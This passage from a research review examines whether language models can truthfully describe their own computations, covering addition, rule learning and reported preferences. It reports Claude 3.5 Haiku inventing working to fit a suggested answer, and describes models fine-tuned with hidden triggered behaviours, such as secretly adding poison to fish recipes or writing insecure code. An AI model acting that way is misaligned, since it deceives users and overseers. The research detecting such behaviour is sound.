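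The false account therefore doesn't show that the model has no representation of the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a working procedure for addition and can also produce a textbook description of a different one, like the sorting machine whose screen displays a rule it doesn't use. The evidence that the model represents parts of the task, and that it doesn't add by carrying, comes from the features and the interventions. That evidence would be just as strong if nobody had asked the model to explain its method. The question also didn't meet the information criterion, because nobody asked whether the model had estimated the size of the sum.

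Sarkar (2024) makes a much stronger claim in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. A model explains its output by running again to produce more text, and Sarkar argues that this text can't reflect the earlier process if the model has no access to information about that process. The addition case fits this claim, but the model does have access to some information about the first calculation. While it writes its explanation, its layers can still draw on activations from earlier tokens, including those that produced "95". Experiments are needed to find out whether a model ever uses this information, since one wrong explanation of one sum can't settle the question.

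### Working out the method from the mistakes

Correct answers don't distinguish between methods, but researchers can learn about a model's method from the sums it gets wrong.

Many models write a sum from left to right, although carries move from right to left. Before writing the first digit of 147 + 255, a model must know whether the tens column will carry, which can depend on the ones column. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead. If the digits in the next column add up to t, the model considers two possible carries,

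⌊t / 10⌋ and ⌊(t + c) / 10⌋,

where c is the largest carry that could reach that column and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If the two agree, the model knows the carry. If they differ, it guesses.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. A carry from the ones column could only make this 14, so the tens column carries 1 either way, and the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, and a carry from the ones column would make this 10, so the first digit could be 3 or 4. A model can't determine which without using the ones digits, 7 and 5. The correct sum is 402.

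Adding more numbers makes the problem worse because the carries can be larger. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the ones column could carry anything from 0 to 3, so the tens column carries 2 or 3. The hundreds digits add up to 6, so the model has to guess whether the answer's hundreds digit is 8 or 9. The ones digits actually add up to 21, which raises the tens column to 30 and makes the answer 901.

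Baeumel and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and two Gemma 2 models, all small open models that write one digit at a time, on five kinds of sum. The models did well when the tens digits alone determined whether to carry into the hundreds, and struggled when those digits added up to 9, as in 246 + 155 = 401 and 256 + 142 = 398. A person who forgot to carry into the hundreds column of 246 + 155 would write 301, but a model that wrongly began with 3 tended to continue with 391, which is much closer to the right answer. Llama 3, which writes three digits at a time, showed the same weakness when a carry had to cross from one group of three to the next.

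The predicted accuracies are less convincing. They treat all totals as equally common. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, and only one forces a guess, so Baeumel and colleagues predict that models will get the first digit right 18.5 / 19 = 97.4 percent of the time. For four numbers, 9 of the 37 possible totals force a guess, which gives 87.8 percent. But with random digits, two digits add up to 9 one time in ten, and four digits give an ambiguous total three times in ten, so the predictions should be 95 and 85 percent. On sums of two numbers, Gemma 2 2B scored 92.2 percent and Mistral 94.0 percent, but Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8 percent. If the digits were random, Gemma 2 9B got at least 88 percent of the ambiguous cases right, so it can't simply have been guessing.

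An intervention on Gemma 2 9B gives more direct evidence that the next column matters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) had identified groups of neurons that handle particular digit positions. While the model computed sums like 347 + 231, whose answer begins with 5, Baeumel and colleagues replaced the activity of the tens neurons with their activity on sums like 347 + 482, where the tens column carries. The probability of 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. The tens neurons therefore carry information about whether to add 1 to the hundreds digit.

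This result also shows that a search for a carry can easily fail. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside models, tested for a carry in two-digit sums. In its example, researchers take a model adding 17 + 25 and replace the supposed carry with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, so the answer should change from 42 to 32. A method trained to locate the carry produced the predicted answer at best 35 percent of the time in a Gemma 2 model and 65 percent in a Llama 3.1 model, compared with 84 to 99 percent for the variables in a multiple-choice task. The neurons that Baeumel and colleagues changed suggest that at least one of these models does have a carry, despite the low score for Gemma 2.

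Larger models make related mistakes. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave leading models of 2025 pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits each and told them to write just the answer. Two kinds of error accounted for 87.9 percent of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9 percent of those by GPT-5 and 92.4 percent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- *Misalignment*, where the model adds digits from the wrong columns. For 555,555 + 123,456, shifting one number by a place gives 5,679,006.
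- *Close carries*, where the model carries although a column adds up to only 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes involved close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads digits in groups of three and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end.

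Errors on close carries are evidence against the schoolbook method. Someone who adds column by column and occasionally forgets to carry should forget as often when a column adds up to 15 as when it adds up to 10. The models' carrying errors clustered at 9 and 10, as we would expect if they were estimating whether a column is large enough to carry rather than calculating its exact sum. Looking one column ahead would also produce some of these errors, but close carries occur in about 20 percent of columns, roughly twice the share that method leaves ambiguous. The study therefore doesn't show that the larger models look only one column ahead.

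Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors were often roughly independent, so a model that gets each close carry wrong with probability p gets a sum with n close carries right with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if p is 2 percent and a sum has 15 close carries, the model would get it right about 74 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python program to add the numbers. When it did, an accurate description of its method would not include carrying or estimating.

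### When the model writes its steps out

In most of these experiments the models had to answer immediately. If a model writes out its working first, it can read "carry 1" in its own text and use it in the next column. A model's statement that it carries digits could therefore be true when it writes out its working, even if the same statement is false when it answers immediately.

Experiments that alter the written steps can test this. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) replaced intermediate results in models' written steps and found that the final answer often changed to match. This didn't always happen, partly because the models had learned shortcuts for some multiplications, such as those involving 0 or 1.

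In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared written and internal carries in Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from successive stages of training. Dalton stopped the model from attending to one written step at a time and measured how much its later predictions changed. In the final version, which was trained by attempting problems with checkable answers, blocking steps about carrying changed predictions more than blocking randomly chosen steps, and more than it did in the earliest version. Blocking steps that repeated the question or added headings had little effect in any version.

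It was harder to show that the model uses its internal carries. Probes could read them from the activations, but changing them rarely had the predicted effect. On 64 pairs of sums, the better of two methods for swapping a carry produced the complete expected answer 12.5 percent of the time in the final version and 1.6 percent in the earliest. The other method never did. Dalton notes that the interventions may have been made in the wrong place, so these failures are weak evidence that the model doesn't use an internal carry.

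A model can rely on a written step without benefiting from it. An intermediate version of Olmo was about as sensitive to steps about carrying as the final version, but writing out its working didn't significantly improve its accuracy. The final version's accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points when it wrote out its working, and that working also helped the other versions more than their own working did.

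A model can also invent written working to fit an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't calculate, and told it that someone had worked out the final answer as 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's working led to those instead. On an easier problem, it calculated the square root of 64 and ignored wrong suggestions.

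Even when a model follows its written steps, they don't show how it carries out the smallest ones. For example, a model may write "6 + 9 = 15" and use the 15 in the next step without writing how it got 15. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably gets at least the last digit from its memorised table.

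## Experiments that teach a model a rule and then ask for it

Researchers had to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition before they could check the model's account of its method, because nobody had chosen that method. It is easier to pick a rule, teach it to a model through examples, and then ask the model what it learned. The tester knows which rule produced the examples, though not necessarily which rule the model learned from them.

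### Sorting strings with GPT-3 and GPT-4

Sherburn and colleagues did most of their work on string sorting by June 2023, so their results are now history, but the design is a good introduction to later experiments. They wrote 29 kinds of rule and set three tasks for each:

- *Classification.* The model sees labelled strings and labels a new one.
- *Multiple choice.* The model sees labelled strings and picks the rule from two options, only one of which fits.
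- *Free-form statement.* The model sees labelled strings and writes the rule in its own words.

They also altered the test strings in 15 ways to check that a model had learned the intended rule and not a similar one. For example, they replaced "cat" with "gato" or "paris" with "parisian", or moved a word. If the rule is that a string contains "dog", only a string containing "DOG" shows whether capital letters matter.

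Without extra training, GPT-3 sorted ordinary strings with over 90 percent accuracy on only five of the 29 rules. Clearer prompts, more examples and written reasoning did not help much. Fine-tuning on 300 problems raised the number to 20, and the researchers kept the ten rules on which the model was now perfect. After fine-tuning on another 500 problems, this time with altered strings, the model sorted well by all ten rules but never stated any of them.

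This fine-tuning covered many rules rather than teaching GPT-3 a single one, so the model still had to infer the rule from the 32 labelled strings in each prompt. The researchers found that 16 strings are enough for a person to work out even the most complex rule. So GPT-3, like GPT-4, could have worked out the rule from its prompt without any self-knowledge, but it failed at that too.

The researchers also tested models without fine-tuning, using 64 labelled strings per prompt. These are averages over each model's three best rules:

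| | Sorts ordinary strings | Sorts altered strings | Picks the rule from two | Writes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3 and GPT-4 sorted about equally well, but only GPT-4 could usually describe how it did so. The three best rules differed between models. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions, while this GPT-3 had only learned to continue text, so some of the gap in their descriptions may come from how well each model interpreted the request.

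If GPT-3 had internal representations of the rules and lacked only the habit of putting them into words, training on explanations should have helped it state them. The researchers trained it on explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, so it couldn't succeed by repeating an explanation it had seen. It scored above 15 percent on only one rule. Similar training for the multiple-choice task worked better, raising the number of rules on which GPT-3 scored above 50 percent from six to nine. The failure to write rules is some evidence that GPT-3 had little internal representation of them, but explanations of nine kinds of rule may also have too little variety to teach a model to put rules into words.

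### Why perfect sorting leaves the rule open

If a tester checks n of N possible strings, there are 2^(N − n) ways to label the remaining strings True or False, all compatible with a perfect score. When each string is five words from a list of 1,000, N is 10¹⁵, so no realistic test comes close to identifying the rule. Most of the alternative rules would be absurd, and testing altered strings helps exclude the plausible ones, but deciding which are plausible requires an assumption about what kinds of rule models learn.

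Whether a model states the expected rule therefore doesn't establish whether it is right about itself. Sherburn and colleagues accepted an unexpected rule if it matched the model's labels on a wide range of strings. This test is sensible, but it can't distinguish between rules that give the same labels on all of those strings.

*Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) reduced this ambiguity by limiting the possible rules. Each example had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high. One rule might require the second attribute to be high and the fifth to be low or medium. Other rules required any one of several conditions, or at least a certain number of them. The models saw 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the researchers checked that only one permitted rule fitted them.

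Four open models, none newer than January 2025, labelled new examples correctly 67 to 83 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Applying the rules they stated to the same examples gave the correct label only 50 to 63 percent of the time. The models never named exactly the right attributes, and on average they listed about seven, nearly all the attributes there were.

These models probably hadn't learned the rule, since a model that had would have labelled almost everything correctly. They may have compared each new example with similar ones in the prompt. If so, the question failed the information criterion, because it was about a rule that the models weren't using. But the rules that the models stated didn't describe what they were doing either. Those rules gave the wrong label in 32 to 39 percent of the cases that the models had labelled correctly.

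The researchers also tested whether the models could write a rule in the required form. When the prompt supplied the relevant attributes and levels, which are the whole answer for the simpler kinds of rule, the models wrote the correct rule at least 81 percent of the time. Expressing the rule was therefore not the main obstacle. When the researchers added one wrong level to each condition, success usually fell, in one case from 81 percent to zero. The models seem to have copied the hint without checking it against the examples, so the test provides little evidence about whether they could find the rule themselves.

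Before training, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, labelled 64 percent of examples correctly and never stated the right rule. After training only on stating rules, it stated 96 percent of new rules correctly, but its labelling accuracy fell to 50 percent. Training on both tasks gave 97 percent for stating and 98 percent for labelling, and the skill carried over to kinds of rule that the training had left out. Because labelling also improved so much, the training probably created a new ability to find rules. A model that had already found them would have labelled more than 64 percent of examples correctly before training.

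### Describing a function learned from scattered examples

A model can study examples in its prompt before it answers. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) prevented this by using the examples only for fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with meaningless names like "rkadzu". One training example might show that the function turns 19 into 6, which could mean that it divides by three and rounds down, or that it subtracts 13. No example contained a definition. They then asked the model, in a new conversation, what the function computes.

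GPT-3.5 wrote correct definitions for most of the simple functions but struggled with ones that both multiply and add. It also did well on functions like x + 883, which are probably uncommon in its earlier training data. To account for lucky guesses, the researchers measured how often it gave the same definition when they asked about a different name. A model that picked one of the 19 functions at random would be right about 5 percent of the time.

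In another task, the training data gave only the distances from "City 50337", which stood for Paris, to known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When asked to name unknown cities like this one, GPT-3.5 was right 56 percent of the time. A person would need several distances and a map to identify the city, and the prompt included neither.

A task with biased coins shows that such learning can combine a great many examples. The share of heads in n flips typically differs from the coin's true probability p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). Telling a coin with p = 0.7 from one with p = 0.8 at 90 percent confidence therefore takes roughly

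n = (1.28 × (√0.21 + √0.16) / 0.1)² ≈ 121

flips, close to the 122 that Treutlein and colleagues calculated. The fine-tuned models often gave the wrong bias when asked. But the probability they assigned to the answer "0.8" revealed which coin they had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Someone who looked only at the answers would have missed most of this information, so here the sensitivity criterion makes a practical difference.

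Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, by putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and not letting the model write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned version on every task, and no better than the baselines on three of the five. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling examples and solving the puzzle when asked. The comparison isn't quite fair, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt made little difference.

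The training examples included no requests for definitions, so the ability to give one can't have come from training on such reports. A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning linked the new name to an operation GPT-3.5 could already describe, such as adding 14. The model would then not have to learn separately how to put the function into words. This would also fit its trouble with more complicated functions, which are less likely to match something it could already describe.

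But a question about "rkadzu" or City 50337 is about a named thing, much like a question about the capital of France. One task had no names. Its training data mixed two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and the model had to pick the functions it had been computing from a list. The model computed the functions almost perfectly but identified them poorly, though better than the baseline. This task came closest to asking the model about itself, and it gave one of the weaker results.

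### Describing a trained tendency

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles over safe ones, without describing the behaviour. When asked directly about themselves, the models could say that they were inclined to take risks, even with no examples in the prompt.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change to a model that produces such reports. They used a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, which is the smallest possible low-rank adapter. Its correction to the weights is the product of one column of numbers b and one row a, so for an input x it adds

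(a · x) b

to the layer's output. The amount depends on the input, but the direction is always that of b.

The researchers repeated three of Betley's settings. In the first, the model learned to prefer risky gambles. In the second, it learned to write insecure software. In the third, it learned to get a person to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without using the word itself. They then asked questions like "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the share of answers that matched the training:

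| | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Larger adapter, all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One added vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

For the last row, Bozoukov and colleagues replaced the adapter with a single vector added to the model's activations, which worked about as well. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and swapping one for the other gave matching answers only 10 to 22 percent of the time. They conclude that the models have no general self-awareness feature.

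These results suggest a simple way for a model to describe itself correctly without examining its own choices. If training adds a constant push towards risk, that push could make the model choose risky gambles and also answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. Training would then have changed both outputs without revealing or creating an ability to introspect. The secret word is a little harder to explain this way, because the model must avoid saying the word during the game and then name it afterwards. The reports were also least accurate on that task. The scores count only what the models said, so they don't show whether the same vector makes a model choose riskier gambles.

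### Comparing hidden preferences with reported ones

A push towards one word could not produce the right answers in an experiment by Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*. They taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 500 separate preferences and then asked for each one as a number. The experiment had four steps:

1. *Draw the weights.* There were 100 characters, and each made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. For each character, the researchers drew five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height.
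2. *Teach the choices.* An option's score is Σ wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the value of attribute i on a common scale and wᵢ is its weight. The character picks the option with the higher score. The models trained on 50 choices by each character and never saw a weight.
3. *Measure the weights that the models use.* The models made 50 new choices for each character. The researchers then used logistic regression to find the five weights that best explained those choices.
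4. *Ask for the weights.* In separate conversations, the models had to consider ten more choices per character and report only how heavily they weighted each attribute.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for ceiling height and 60 for natural light. A condo with values of 0.9 and 0.5 scores −72 + 30 = −42, and one with 0.2 and 0.3 scores −16 + 18 = 2, so Macbeth chooses the second, which is darker and has a lower ceiling. Most people would choose the first, so a model that relied on common preferences would report the wrong weights.

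The models learned the choices well. The weights they used correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. Their reports correlated with the weights they used at 0.54 and 0.50. The researchers also put the same questions to the original models, which had never trained on the choices, and this provides a check on lucky guesses and common sense. For these models, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

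Comparing the reports with the weights the models used, rather than the intended ones, was right because a model that learned a preference imperfectly should report the imperfect version. But 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and errors in the estimate lower the correlation, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher than 0.54.

Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the weights. They showed the models the correct weights for 50 characters, tested them on the other 50, and then swapped the two halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The best result the researchers knew of for people in similar tasks was about 0.80.

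Because the weights were random, Thor's can't be inferred from Macbeth's. The training on reports therefore can't have supplied the information about the characters used for testing. That information must already have been in the model, and in that sense the training revealed it. The training may still have created or improved the model's ability to use the information in its answers.

The models may also simply have learned how to use the scale. If a model tends to avoid negative numbers, it will report a strong dislike as a weak liking, which lowers the correlation even if the model has the right information. Fifty sets of correct answers, about half of them negative, could correct that tendency without improving the model's access to the information.

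This possibility matters more for the last experiment, which used 100 new characters for whom the models had learned no special preferences. Training on reports raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues take this as a sign that the models got better at explaining their decisions in general. But the models based these characters' preferences on ordinary ideas about what such people would like, and they could use the same ideas to write the reports. Better use of the scale would then be enough to raise the correlations.

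*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) calls Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in the field, but adds that it concerns stable traits and not the calculation behind a single answer. Plunkett and colleagues say that fine-tuning might have given the models a disposition to report the right weights without introspecting. Atkinson and colleagues later studied how such reports arise inside a model. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested a separate question, whether a model knows more about itself than an outside observer could, by comparing models' predictions of their own behaviour with other models' predictions of it.

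### Training a model to report a hidden behaviour

Models often don't report behaviours that appear only under rare conditions. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) studies versions of Qwen3-14B that had learned such behaviours. One answered entirely in French whenever the prompt contained a rare marker. Another gave safe recipes in general but added a poisonous ingredient when someone asked for fish.

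Asked whether there is anything unusual about how it responds, such a model tends to answer that it is helpful and harmless. The researchers suspected that the behaviour has a direction in the model's activations, but that this direction plays no part in the answer to a general question. They averaged the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and subtracted its average on ordinary prompts to get a behaviour direction v. Then they trained an extra adapter to keep v active while the model describes itself. For an activation h, the relevant part of the training penalty is

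max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v)),

where cos(h, v) measures how closely the two directions agree. The penalty disappears once the agreement reaches 0.2. On its own, this could make the model start answering in French instead of saying that it sometimes does so. A second penalty therefore keeps the activations close to those of a model that is *describing* a behaviour in English.

The trained models reported the hidden behaviour in all seven cases. An earlier method, which trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours and then applies it to new models, worked perfectly in some cases and failed completely in others. Where it failed, it reported a made-up behaviour more than 95 percent of the time.

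Here the researchers built a route from the behaviour to the report, so success doesn't show that the model had one before. It does show that the model's earlier failure to report the behaviour was poor evidence that nothing inside it represented that behaviour. Although the researchers calculated v from the fine-tuning data, this didn't give the model a ready-made answer, because v is a list of numbers that the model had to turn into a sentence. With a random direction in place of v, the method produced no correct report. Kutsyk and Zieliński also found that some reports predicted harmful behaviour well beyond what the training examples contained, so the model was doing more than summarising its data.

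The method encourages models to make up behaviours, because some of the practice answers begin "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that", and a model without a hidden behaviour still has to finish the sentence. The researchers therefore included a model of this kind as a control, and any tester who uses such prompts should do the same.

### Stating a rule without carrying it out

The opposite failure is also common. In *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), models learn a rule from a video or a text and then have to follow it while using a computer or controlling a simulated robot. For example, a model may have to load four coloured blocks into a box in the order shown in a video. Each task has three versions with different rules, and the models almost never succeed if they aren't given the rule.

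Before the model acts, the researchers ask a multiple-choice question about the rule. They ask it in a separate copy of the conversation, so the answer can't help the model later. With rules shown on video, GPT-6 Astra did as follows:

| | Identifies the rule | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 97.3% | 57.7% |
| Robot | 98.0% | 19.6% |

Across 54 tasks, each in three versions, the three models tested this way identified the rule but failed the task in 53 to 69 percent of cases. They gave a wrong answer about the rule and then succeeded at the task in at most 6 percent of cases.

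A model can follow the rule and still fail the task. In one robot run, GPT-6 Astra named the correct order of blocks and began with the right one, but the block didn't settle into place. The model tried to pick it up again several times and then gave up. It knew the rule and was following it, but it couldn't control the robot well enough. In the main tests, about 27 percent of its failed computer runs earned partial credit for steps that the rule governed. In some of the other failures, the model may have known the rule and ignored it, but the results don't show how many.

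Picking a rule from a list is also easier than stating it. GLM-5.3-Flash completed only 5.9 percent of the robot tasks. It answered every robot question correctly, but nobody asked it to write the rules in its own words.

Some successes in the same benchmark didn't require a rule. On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker models succeeded 84.6 percent of the time when the test repeated exactly the situation in the video, but 46.2 percent of the time when the items were changed. These models had often copied what they saw, so they may have had no rule to report.

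Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked models to state rules in their own words. In their text game, Hero's Journey, a warrior must defeat a guardian whose class and role determine which weapon works, or which extra steps the warrior must take. The model reads accounts of earlier adventures that contain enough information to work out the rule. Another model grades its statement of the rule from 0 to 2, and people who graded a sample largely agreed with the second model's grades.

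The game rewards quick success, because a model could otherwise win by trying every weapon. If trying everything takes n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

With ten possible weapons, success on the first attempt scores 1, success on the second scores 0.44, and success on the tenth scores 0.

Across six models and eight tasks, the scores for stating rules and for playing had a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.85 for the seven people who also played, and 0.36 for models on the tasks with hidden steps, which was not statistically significant. Some models played fairly well while stating almost nothing correctly, and they did better than people who had missed the rule.

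Zheng and colleagues suspected that the models were copying answers from the accounts. If the accounts mention only two weapons and one of them is right, a model that picks one of the two at random will succeed half the time. In one task, the models' success rate rose and fell with the chance of guessing correctly this way, and they did worse when given the rest of the information needed to work out the rule. So in at least some of the cases where a model succeeded without stating the rule correctly, it was not using the rule either.

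The game also produced a gap in the other direction, with GPT-5.4-mini scoring higher when it only had to name the right weapon or steps than when it had to play. The difference was about 10 points on weapon tasks and 27 on tasks with hidden steps. Qwen3.5-27B also did better at naming weapons, by 20 points, but on tasks with hidden steps it scored 11 points higher when playing. The scoring may explain part of this reversal, because a player gets some credit for succeeding on a second attempt, while the direct question allows only one attempt.

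### Whether saying and doing rely on separate stores

So models sometimes follow a rule they can't state and sometimes state a rule they don't follow. Neuropsychologists often infer that the brain has separate systems for two abilities when some patients lose one and others lose the other. By the same reasoning, a model might keep one representation of a rule for following it and another for describing it.

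A single representation can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model has the chance to learn a rule in 100 cases and learns it in 80. Among those 80, it follows the rule in three quarters and states it in half, and whether it does one is independent of whether it does the other. The model then both follows and states the rule in 30 cases, only follows it in 30, only states it in 10, and does neither in 30. Both kinds of failure occur even though the model never has more than one representation of the rule, because following it and stating it can fail separately.

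The correlation of 0.54 in Hero's Journey doesn't show whether following and stating a rule depend on the same representation either. In the imaginary cases, the two are positively correlated (at 0.25) because both need the same representation. But two separate representations could also produce a correlation if stronger models form both more often, or if both are easier to form for easy rules. The 0.54 also compares averages across models and tasks, so it doesn't show that a model that states a rule in one game is more likely to follow it in that game.

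The two kinds of failure also come from very different tests. GPT-3 had to give a one-word label and then write a sentence, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to pick from a list and then operate a robot. Each model failed at the harder task. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same rules, with both tasks about equally hard.

The small Qwen model from *Beyond Prediction* comes closest. Before training, it labelled examples a little better than chance and stated no rules. After training on stating rules, it stated almost all of them but labelled at chance. This shows that learning to state a rule doesn't automatically help a model apply it. But after practising only writing rules, the model may have stopped responding properly to requests for labels. A model that always gave the same label would score exactly 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of both. Training on both tasks gave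 excellent results on both, which could happen whether the model stores the rule once for both tasks or separately for each.

Interventions could provide better evidence. If changing a single state inside a model changed both its choices and its description of them, and the two still matched, both would probably depend on that state. If one state affected only the choices and another only the description, separate representations would be more likely, although the second state might just be a later step in producing the description. Plunkett's task would suit this kind of test because the choices and the reports both yield numbers. A researcher could try to reverse Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings and see whether the reported weight also changes sign.

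## Why a representation may not reach the report

Atkinson and colleagues have come close to running such a test. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, on Plunkett's preference task and looked for the parts of the network that produced its choices and those that produced its reports. After 1,000 training steps, an internal state steered the model's choices, but its reports mostly did not reflect that state. By step 3,000, after further training only on making choices, its reports did reflect it.

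A model's report can omit a representation for different reasons. The information may never reach the parts of the network that produce the report, which is a failure of access. It may reach them but not affect the answer, for example because the model answers yes to every question. The model may also have learned in training to deny that it has internal states. A better prompt might overcome a learned denial, but it is less likely to help if the information never reaches the parts that produce the report.

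### Tastes that sit too late in the network

The model had learned the tastes in a low-rank adapter, so Atkinson and colleagues could remove it layer by layer. They did this once from the input end and once from the output end, and noted the layer at which the model had lost about half of the effect. This layer was five or six layers earlier in the version with accurate reports. They therefore suspect that accurate reports depend on how early in the network the tastes are located.

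This proposal depends on the order in which layers run. Suppose layers 40 to 45 turn a preference into a number. If the adapter adds Gregor Samsa's dislike of noise at layer 38, those layers can use it. If the adapter adds it at layer 49, the dislike can still affect the choice between two washing machines, because the model's answer is computed after the last layer, but layers 40 to 45 have already run. Moving on to the next token doesn't help, because layer 40 can read only what earlier tokens contained at that depth, not what layer 49 added later. The information can get back to the earlier layers only if the model writes it down and then reads its own text.

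The layer removals show only that the location of the tastes and the accuracy of the reports changed together. A second experiment provides the best evidence for the proposal, because the researchers changed the location themselves, by choosing which layers to train, and the accuracy of the reports changed with it. When they trained an adapter on all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model learned to choose well but not to report. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still learned to choose well, and its reports became markedly more accurate. A smaller adapter has fewer numbers to learn, which might have helped for some unrelated reason, so they also trained only the later layers. With the first 20 or more layers frozen, the reports were unrelated to the choices, and with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen, the correlation was negative.

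The negative correlations are odd. Two smaller models in the same family, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that these models represent the tastes only in the late layers. That would explain reports unrelated to the choices, but not reports that tend to be the opposite of them.

They then tested whether models that report accurately use the same parts of the network for choosing and for reporting. They froze the 1,000-step and 3,000-step versions of Qwen3-32B and taught each a new character with a tiny adapter. This gave 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had learned the same character from the same data and chose about equally well, but one model's reports correlated with its choices at more than 0.9 and the other's at less than 0.3.

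To compare the two tasks, the researchers turned the extra adapter up gradually from off to full strength. They estimated how much each of its outputs contributed to the change in the model's predictions, once while the model chose and once while it reported. This gives two long lists of numbers, a for choosing and b for reporting, with a similarity of

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

The similarity is 1 if the same outputs matter in the same proportions for both tasks, and about 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choosing also peaked at layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but at layer 49 in the others.

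These contributions are estimates, so the researchers checked them by switching on only the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task and measuring how well those parts worked for the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

The similarity scores are better for comparing groups than for judging a single model. They varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.26 among the accurate reporters and 0.10 among the others. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would have the higher score only about 82 percent of the time. All the accurate reporters were built on the 3,000-step model and all the others on the 1,000-step model, so the extra training might have raised the similarity for some other reason. Comparing 100 characters within the 1,000-step model avoids this problem.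 The correlation between similarity and report accuracy in that comparison was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

The delay between learning to choose and learning to report may be peculiar to Qwen. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the training on two sizes of Google's Gemma 4, and only the larger one, with 31 billion parameters, ever both chose well and reported accurately. Gemma's reports either became more accurate as its choices improved or stayed inaccurate, and never caught up later. In the accurate version they examined, the tastes were again represented in earlier layers. Nobody has explained why the tastes moved in Qwen3-32B, since the training rewarded only choices. The tastes were also simple weighted sums of five attributes, and the results might differ for a rule with several steps.

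When Qwen3-32B answered without writing out its reasoning, its reports matched its choices moderately well before training, probably because both followed common sense. During training, the match collapsed and then recovered. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the match did not collapse. One possible explanation is that the written text carried information from late layers back to the early ones. But the model might also have reasoned its way to the same common-sense preferences in both tasks and ignored the tastes it had learned. By the end of training, its reports also matched the intended tastes, which common sense can't explain because the tastes were random. It is still unclear which explanation holds for the early versions of the model.

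### Information that guides behaviour but not reports

Even in the right layers, a model's reports may draw on only a small part of what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, looks for this part in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers measured how small changes in each layer's activations affect what the model goes on to write, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts. The average for layer ℓ is a matrix

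J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)],

where h(ℓ) is the activation at that layer and h(final) is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. From this matrix they calculated one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Adding the direction for "France" makes the model more likely to say "France" at some point, though not necessarily straight away.

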